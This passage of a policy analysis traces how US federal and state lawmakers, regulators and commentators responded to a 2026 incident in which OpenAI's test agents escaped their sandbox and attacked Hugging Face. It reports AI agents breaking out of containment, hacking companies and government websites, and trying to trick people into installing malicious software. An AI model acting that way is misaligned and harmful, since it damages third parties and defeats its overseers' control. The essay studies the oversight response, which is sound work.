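
Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was among the first to respond to the incident with a bill, the Kill Switch Act, which would let federal authorities halt AI models. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), his office's article of 6 August, used the OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins as its main examples and pointed out that a person who did the same would have committed a felony. According to LaCasse, Lieu called for a kill switch again after Coxon resigned.

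Six House members from both parties proposed a different bill within days of OpenAI's disclosure. According to a news report republished by Representative Lieu's office, the bill would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them for independent security audits, and the Commerce Department would accredit the auditors. A bill of that kind takes time to write, so work on it may have begun before the incident. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, had released a framework for regulating advanced AI in early June, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026). Trahan was already speaking of an "urgent need" for federal rules. If the July bill grew out of that framework, the incident may have affected its timing more than its content.

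In the Senate, supporters of two safety bills tried to pass them by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single objection can stop. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried this in mid-September with the AI Emergency Button Act, but an objection blocked it. The Express Tribune (2026) described the act as a kill-switch bill in *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*. Later that month, a Republican objection also stopped a bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

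These defeats show that neither the July incident nor Coxon's warning had created the near-total agreement this procedure needs. Neither bill came to an ordinary vote, so the defeats don't show that most senators opposed them. A more favorable sign came from the House in October, when Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of its Energy and Commerce Committee, said he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue".

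### The White House accord and the auditor deadline

Earlier in September, President Trump had dismissed AI safety warnings as a "hoax", and on 19 September he promised not to "hinder or stifle" the industry's growth. Ten days later he signed the accord with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. According to Lau and colleagues, participating companies agreed to have internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, independent external auditors, and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings.

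More recent events explain the accord's timing better than the July incident does. In the last week of September, news broke that OpenAI's agents had accessed US government websites, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. On the day of the accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed staff warnings that model tests were poorly supervised. Amodei and Altman had promised on 12 September to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, so at least two of the signatories had already accepted part of the accord's requirements. The July incident had contributed to some of this pressure, but by then it was one of many causes.

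In October the White House set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. At its first meeting, the force ordered a report on the risks of AI in hacking, biology and loss of control, and began work on a way for companies to report incidents (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). A federal reporting system could fill the gap that the July incident exposed in California's SB 53, depending on which incidents it covers.

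*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the force then gave frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. That deadline is a year before Illinois begins requiring audits and two years before California must open its registry. California has until January 2028 to decide how it will recognize competent auditors, so the companies will have to choose theirs without that guidance.

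The deadline's effect is less clear. The accord is voluntary, and a company that hires an auditor on time could still restrict what the auditor sees. An auditor who examined only models ready for release would have missed the July research model.

### State investigations and California's lawsuit

State attorneys general acted against OpenAI without new AI laws. In August, Alabama Attorney General Steve Marshall issued a subpoena over what the state called a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards" in the Hugging Face attack, according to his office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Florida went further in September and tried to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, Lau and colleagues reported.

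On 16 November, Rob Bonta filed a suit under general state law asking a court to order changes at OpenAI. It is California's most direct official response to the incident. The two auditor laws would not have given him a better claim even if they had been in effect.

The suit somewhat weakens the argument that the incident showed a need for new laws, because California already had a way to pursue OpenAI. But Bonta sued four months after the attack, long after the agents had left Hugging Face's systems. A lawsuit may deter other companies from running such careless tests, but an auditor or regulator with access to OpenAI's records would have had a chance to stop OpenAI's test before the attack.

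### The MONITOR, FRONTIER and SAFE AI bills

By early December, Congress had three detailed proposals for regulating the most advanced AI. Hashim and colleagues write that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Sen. Adam Schiff | Rep. Lori Trahan | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
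| Main approach | A license before a model's release | Evaluation without binding federal safety standards | Binding standards, with government evaluators inside companies |
| Who tests models? | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | The government |

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to addressing the July incident because it would require tests before a company uses a model internally. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which would answer Hawley's question to Altman, "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?" Hugging Face would have had a much clearer claim under such a law. But OpenAI's agents escaped during training and evaluation, so a rule about testing before internal use might have come too late, unless evaluators already on site noticed the message board.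 Most of the bill's measures would also not take effect for 18 months.

MONITOR's license would do less to address a case like the July incident if it applied only to models that a company wanted to release. Unlike SB 813, however, MONITOR and FRONTIER would make independent verification organizations part of a compulsory system.

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift. The earlier version of FRONTIER would have, and many Democrats rejected it for that reason. In October, Hashim argued that recent rogue AI incidents and the backlash to them had made it untenable to override state laws without an equivalent federal standard. That is plausible, but the Democrats' victory in the November elections explains the shift at least as well, because any sponsor now needs votes from a party that already disliked overriding state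 laws.

### Which actions cite the July incident

The table sorts the main actions by the reasons that officials, or people close to them, gave.

| Reason given | Actions |
|---|---|
| The July incident, alone or with other AI incidents | Lieu's case for a kill switch; the House letters of 31 July and 10 August; Alabama's subpoena; the Sanders and Casar ban; Blumenthal's letter; Van Hollen's request; California's lawsuit |
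| The July incident and the researchers' warnings | Hawley's inquiry |
| Another cause | The Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune bill (Coxon's resignation, and biological and nuclear risks) |
| AI safety in general, or no particular event | Kennedy's and Warner's bills; the White House accord; the auditor deadline; the MONITOR, FRONTIER and SAFE AI bills |

The last row is the least certain, because it relies on news summaries and a sponsor may well have mentioned Hugging Face in a speech. A bill meant to last also needs a broader justification than one company's accident, so a bill's failure to mention the July incident is weak evidence that the incident had no influence.

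The actions from before 8 September best separate the effects of the incident from those of the resignation. They show that the attack on Hugging Face was enough by itself to produce letters, a subpoena and proposed bills, though not a congressional hearing. After Coxon's thread, people increasingly cited the two together. On 16 September the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organizations asked Senate leaders for binding standards and compulsory independent audits. They cited "this summer’s wave of multi-agent AI incidents and multiple whistleblower accounts", without suggesting that either would have been enough alone.

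## The commentators' case for the link and the objections to it

Several commentators thought the July incident had changed the public mood or pushed Congress to focus more on AI, but hardly anyone argued under their own name that it had caused SB 813 and AB 1405 to pass.

### Commentators who claimed a cause

On 31 July Transformer predicted that AI development would soon slow, largely because of the hack. It reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called the hack "the first security incident that I have felt very viscerally". Employees of leading AI companies had signed the open letter on pacing AI that week. This is good evidence of how people in the industry felt, but little evidence of how legislators did.

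Lambert gave the most developed causal account, on 10 September. He wrote that people had been "striking matches" about AI risk for years, but the ground was too damp for the fire to spread. In his view, the July incident and AI's scientific breakthroughs dried the ground by leading more people outside the industry to think they should care about AI. The fire spread when Coxon struck another match, with no idea what would follow. Lambert added that fear is the simplest story to tell, and he suspected that many of the politicians who spoke up were joining an already rising issue. He is skeptical of the extinction warnings himself, so he had no obvious motive to exaggerate.

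One of Lambert's examples is weak because OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes result on the day Coxon posted, leaving very little time for it to influence the reaction. The incident is a better example, but its effect is hard to isolate. Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February, before the incident, drew far less attention than Coxon's, but seven months of other AI news also separated the two. Lambert was also explaining the reaction to Coxon, not California's legislation. The legislature had passed both bills more than a week before Coxon posted, so his account could explain at most Newsom's decision to sign them.

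LaCasse, writing the same day for a privacy professionals' association, claimed in his headline that autonomous cyberattacks were fuelling Congress's focus on AI. In the article he wrote more cautiously that lawmakers were making proposals "amid growing concerns" about developers losing control of their models. He covered the California laws under a separate heading and attributed them instead to the state's wish to lead on AI as it had on privacy.

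*OpenAI Endorses California Safety Bills* (Nair, 2026) came closest to connecting the incident with the two laws. The article, also from 10 September, says the hack "clearly accelerated" OpenAI's turn toward regulation and treats the company's endorsement of the bills as part of that turn. It offers no evidence for this. The site calls Nair a "Forkast mind", which suggests that an AI wrote the article, and the article wrongly says that SB 813 mandates risk assessments.

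### Commentators who reported the events together

Other writers mentioned both the incident and the laws without claiming that one led to the other. The CSIS podcast's reading list has the text of SB 813 next to METR's investigation. In their roundup of 1 October, Lau and colleagues wrote that August's worries about AI and cybersecurity had "evolved" into fear of losing control of AI. That claim concerns public opinion, and they covered the two laws separately, among the many technology bills Newsom signed in September.

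StateScoop's 11 September article quoted Newsom on "recent incidents", but itself attributed the laws to the spread of AI through government services and critical infrastructure. It also mentioned Illinois's audit law. These reasons, like LaCasse's comparison with privacy, would have applied even if OpenAI's agents had never left their sandbox.

Journalists connected the incidents much more directly with what Newsom did next. The summary of Kuang's article on the executive order of 18 September described him as "facing alarm over rogue AI incidents". The summary of Santa Monica Daily Press' *California Takes Action on AI Safety with Kill Switch* (2026), a CalMatters opinion piece published on 12 October, presented the state's new oversight as a way to prevent incidents like the Hugging Face hack. Readers of these pieces could easily apply the same explanation to the laws Newsom had signed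 nine days before the order.

Two early articles were about what should happen after the incident. The day after OpenAI's admission, Fortune's *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) asked whether the incident would finally lead to AI safety regulation. On 28 July, Helen Toner, who runs a technology policy center at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, argued in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026) that the incident exposed "a huge blind spot in AI policy". Both articles appeared before the final votes in California, so they may have added to the pressure on legislators, but they aren't evidence of how legislators responded.

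### From the attack to the laws

Anyone who claims that the attack led to the laws has to show that the attack raised concern, that the concern changed what legislators or companies did, and that this change produced SB 813 and AB 1405.

The attack clearly alarmed people who already followed AI, but it is less clear how far the alarm spread. In the same week that Transformer described a shift in mood, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained that few people "seem ready to acknowledge the implications". In early September, Irwin still found most Americans more worried about data centers. But a bill can pass without widespread public alarm if a majority of legislators support it, and some state legislators were certainly alarmed.

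On 3 September the lead sponsors of the frontier AI laws in New York, Illinois and California, including Scott Wiener, published *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). They called recent reports of agents hacking companies "a warning shot to us all". Because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, they wanted AI companies to negotiate a slower pace of development among themselves, with outside verification. They did not mention SB 813 or AB 1405, which Wiener's legislature had passed four days earlier. The statement is good evidence that the incident worried legislators, but they asked for a voluntary agreement between companies.

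Representative Ro Khanna, who had opposed SB 1047 in 2024, also shifted toward regulation. By 10 September 2026, according to Semafor, he had posted a plan to certify new models, impose criminal penalties on companies and create a federal agency. Coxon's thread could explain the plan's timing at least as well as the July incident could.

The best evidence of changed behavior concerns OpenAI. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reported that the company had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. By August 2026, OpenAI wanted the law extended to training and evaluation, where its own agents had escaped. It is hard to see why it would have proposed this then without the Hugging Face attack.

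OpenAI explained its support for the auditor bills differently. Lehane wrote on 9 September that the company had reconsidered some bills "in light of the recent jump in capabilities". He cited GPT-6 Astra, early signs that AI was speeding up AI research, and an essay by Jakub Pachocki, but did not name Hugging Face. The omission proves little, because a company would rather discuss its progress than its accident. Lehane's post also asked for a requirement to notify any organization whose security a model circumvents during testing. The July incident plainly prompted that request, but neither auditor law contains such a requirement.

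The argument is weakest in connecting the attack to the laws. The change in OpenAI's behavior that most clearly followed from the attack was its proposal on SB 53, a different statute, and it endorsed the auditor bills only after they had passed. If the attack influenced legislators, it most likely influenced the committee that released AB 1405 after holding it for a year, but no member has publicly credited the incident.

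According to Lau and colleagues, on 10 September Newsom signed another law from the same session, SB 1119, which requires outside child safety audits of companion chatbots. So in August 2026 California's legislature made audits compulsory for chatbots that talk to children but left them optional for the most advanced models, a few weeks after one of those models had led an attack on another company. If the attack had been driving its work on audits, the legislature would probably have started with those models.

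### Focusing events and policy windows

Political scientists call a sudden harm that moves an issue up the agenda a "focusing event." Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997), a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, extends the term to events that merely suggest greater harm to come. His definition also requires the event to be fairly rare, to affect a particular place or community, and to become known to the public and policymakers at about the same time.

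The Exxon Valdez oil spill is a standard example. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for more than a decade when the tanker ran aground off Alaska in March 1989. The spill broke the deadlock, and the following year Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, which dealt with what had gone wrong and required new tankers to have double hulls.

The July incident fits Birkland's definition fairly well. The damage was modest but suggested that worse could follow, and most people learned on 21 July that OpenAI was responsible. The incident didn't stay unusual for long, because Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models nine days later. One would expect a focusing event to lead to more hearings, advocates who constantly cite the event, and rules aimed at its cause. California held a hearing at which officials discussed the attack, but the bills' final texts contain nothing about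 test environments.

Some observers thought the event that would really change politics was still to come. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, quoted the forecaster Nate Silver in November. Silver predicted, with medium confidence, that about one major AI disruption to banking, aviation or a similar system would be enough to change very rapidly what policies people considered acceptable.

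John Kingdon's account of policy windows, from *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), fits California better. Kingdon thought problems, proposals and political circumstances develop largely independently. Specialists and advocates work on proposals for years, often before anyone in power is interested. When a problem suddenly gets attention, or the political situation changes, a window opens, and advocates try to attach the proposal they already have to the current problem. The window soon closes, so a bill that is already written has a large advantage, even over better ideas that have not been drafted.

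This would explain how the Hugging Face attack could have helped a law that would have done little about it. Fathom and McNerney had been working on SB 813 since early 2025, while OpenAI proposed its more relevant change to SB 53 ten days before the session ended. Kingdon also thought that a disaster rarely brings an issue to prominence by itself and more often reinforces an existing concern. Newsom's remark that recent incidents "reinforce" what California already recognized closely fits this view.

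| | After a focusing event | Through a policy window | In California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the proposal | An old bill or a new one | A bill that was ready beforehand | Two bills from 2025 |
| Subject of the law | The cause of the event | Possibly something else | Auditors' qualifications and conduct |
| Backers' arguments | They cite the event | They cite the event | Staff analyses of the bills do not mention it |

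The last row is a problem for both ideas, because advocates who were using the attack to sell the bills should have referred to it more in the written case for them. Kingdon's account has a further weakness here, because some windows open on a schedule, such as when a law comes up for renewal. The end of a legislative session can work similarly, and ready-made bills would have passed through that window with or without the incident. Lehane used the phrase "policy window" in the title of his post, but he thought AI's growing capabilities had opened it.

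The proposals California published in November would be a better test, because the state linked them directly to escapes. Hashim and colleagues reported that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra had promised to work with the legislature on them starting in January. If the proposals pass largely unchanged, their passage will be much stronger evidence of a focusing event than the auditor laws are.

### Other explanations for the laws

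The simplest alternative explanation is that the bills were already advancing, as was audit policy elsewhere. Illinois enacted compulsory audits days before the break-in. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) also cites AVERI, an organization that promotes AI audits, as noting that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already required signatories to give qualified outside evaluators adequate access. A defender of the link can reply that AB 1405 was not advancing, and that the committee might not have agreed to its authors' plan to revive it.

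The legislative calendar also explains a lot. California's two-year session ended on 31 August, and bills introduced in 2025 had to pass by then or fail. Newsom then had until 30 September to act on them. Lau and colleagues list 35 bills that he signed that month on AI auditors, children's online safety, data centers and other uses of AI. They call September the last month of his tenure, but it was only the end of his last season for signing bills, and he was still governor in November. Two auditor laws among 35 bills don't need a special explanation. But the deadline explains when legislators voted better than how they voted, since many bills fail at the end of a session. It also doesn't explain why Newsom signed these two within about a day of receiving them, three weeks before his deadline.

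Industry support also predated the incident. In May, Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* (2026) reported that OpenAI had endorsed Illinois's approach, including its mandatory audits. Lehane called the strategy "reverse federalism". With Congress deadlocked, the company would support similar laws in several states until they amounted to a national standard. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) made the case again on 15 July, the day before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and six days before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. So OpenAI had reasons to back California's bills that were unrelated to the incident.

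Some people saw a more self-interested motive. Darren Kimura, who runs AI Squared, a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI's proposed changes to SB 53 could create a "moat" against smaller competitors by raising their costs. A year earlier, OpenAI had itself warned Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs that young companies often could not. Kimura accepted that the protections might also be necessary. His argument applies much better to SB 53 than to the auditor laws, which impose almost all their duties on auditors.

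The best reply to the industry explanation is that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the bills very late, and the Business Software Alliance never supported them. OpenAI's position also changed more than its own account suggests. Lehane lists SB 53 among the laws the company "has supported", without mentioning that it lobbied against the bill in 2025. The Hugging Face attack is probably at least part of the reason OpenAI's position changed between 2025 and August 2026, although the shift had begun by May, when the company endorsed audits.

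Other AI incidents may have mattered as much as this one. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* covered both companies' escapes together and also reported nationwide protests against data centers in July. Bores and colleagues' list of alarming behavior included hacking and agents trying to trick people into installing malicious software. A legislator who read all this would have had trouble saying which incident had changed their mind. But OpenAI's disclosure came first, and Transformer reported that Anthropic's break-ins had gone unnoticed for months. The attack on Hugging Face may have prompted Anthropic to go back and look for them, though this is a guess from the timing. If it did, some of the later alarm was an indirect effect of the July incident.

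Elections gave politicians another reason to act. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cited a poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity". In another poll, 60% of voters, and 65% of swing voters, thought AI executives were telling the truth about real dangers. With midterms in November and President Trump calling the warnings a hoax, a Democratic governor had an obvious incentive to be seen regulating AI. But the article appeared on 18 September, after Coxon's thread, so these figures are weak evidence of what legislators thought voters wanted in August. A registry of auditors that opens in 2029 also seems unlikely to win many votes in 2026, and SB 813 passed with so little opposition that supporting it barely distinguished one candidate from another.
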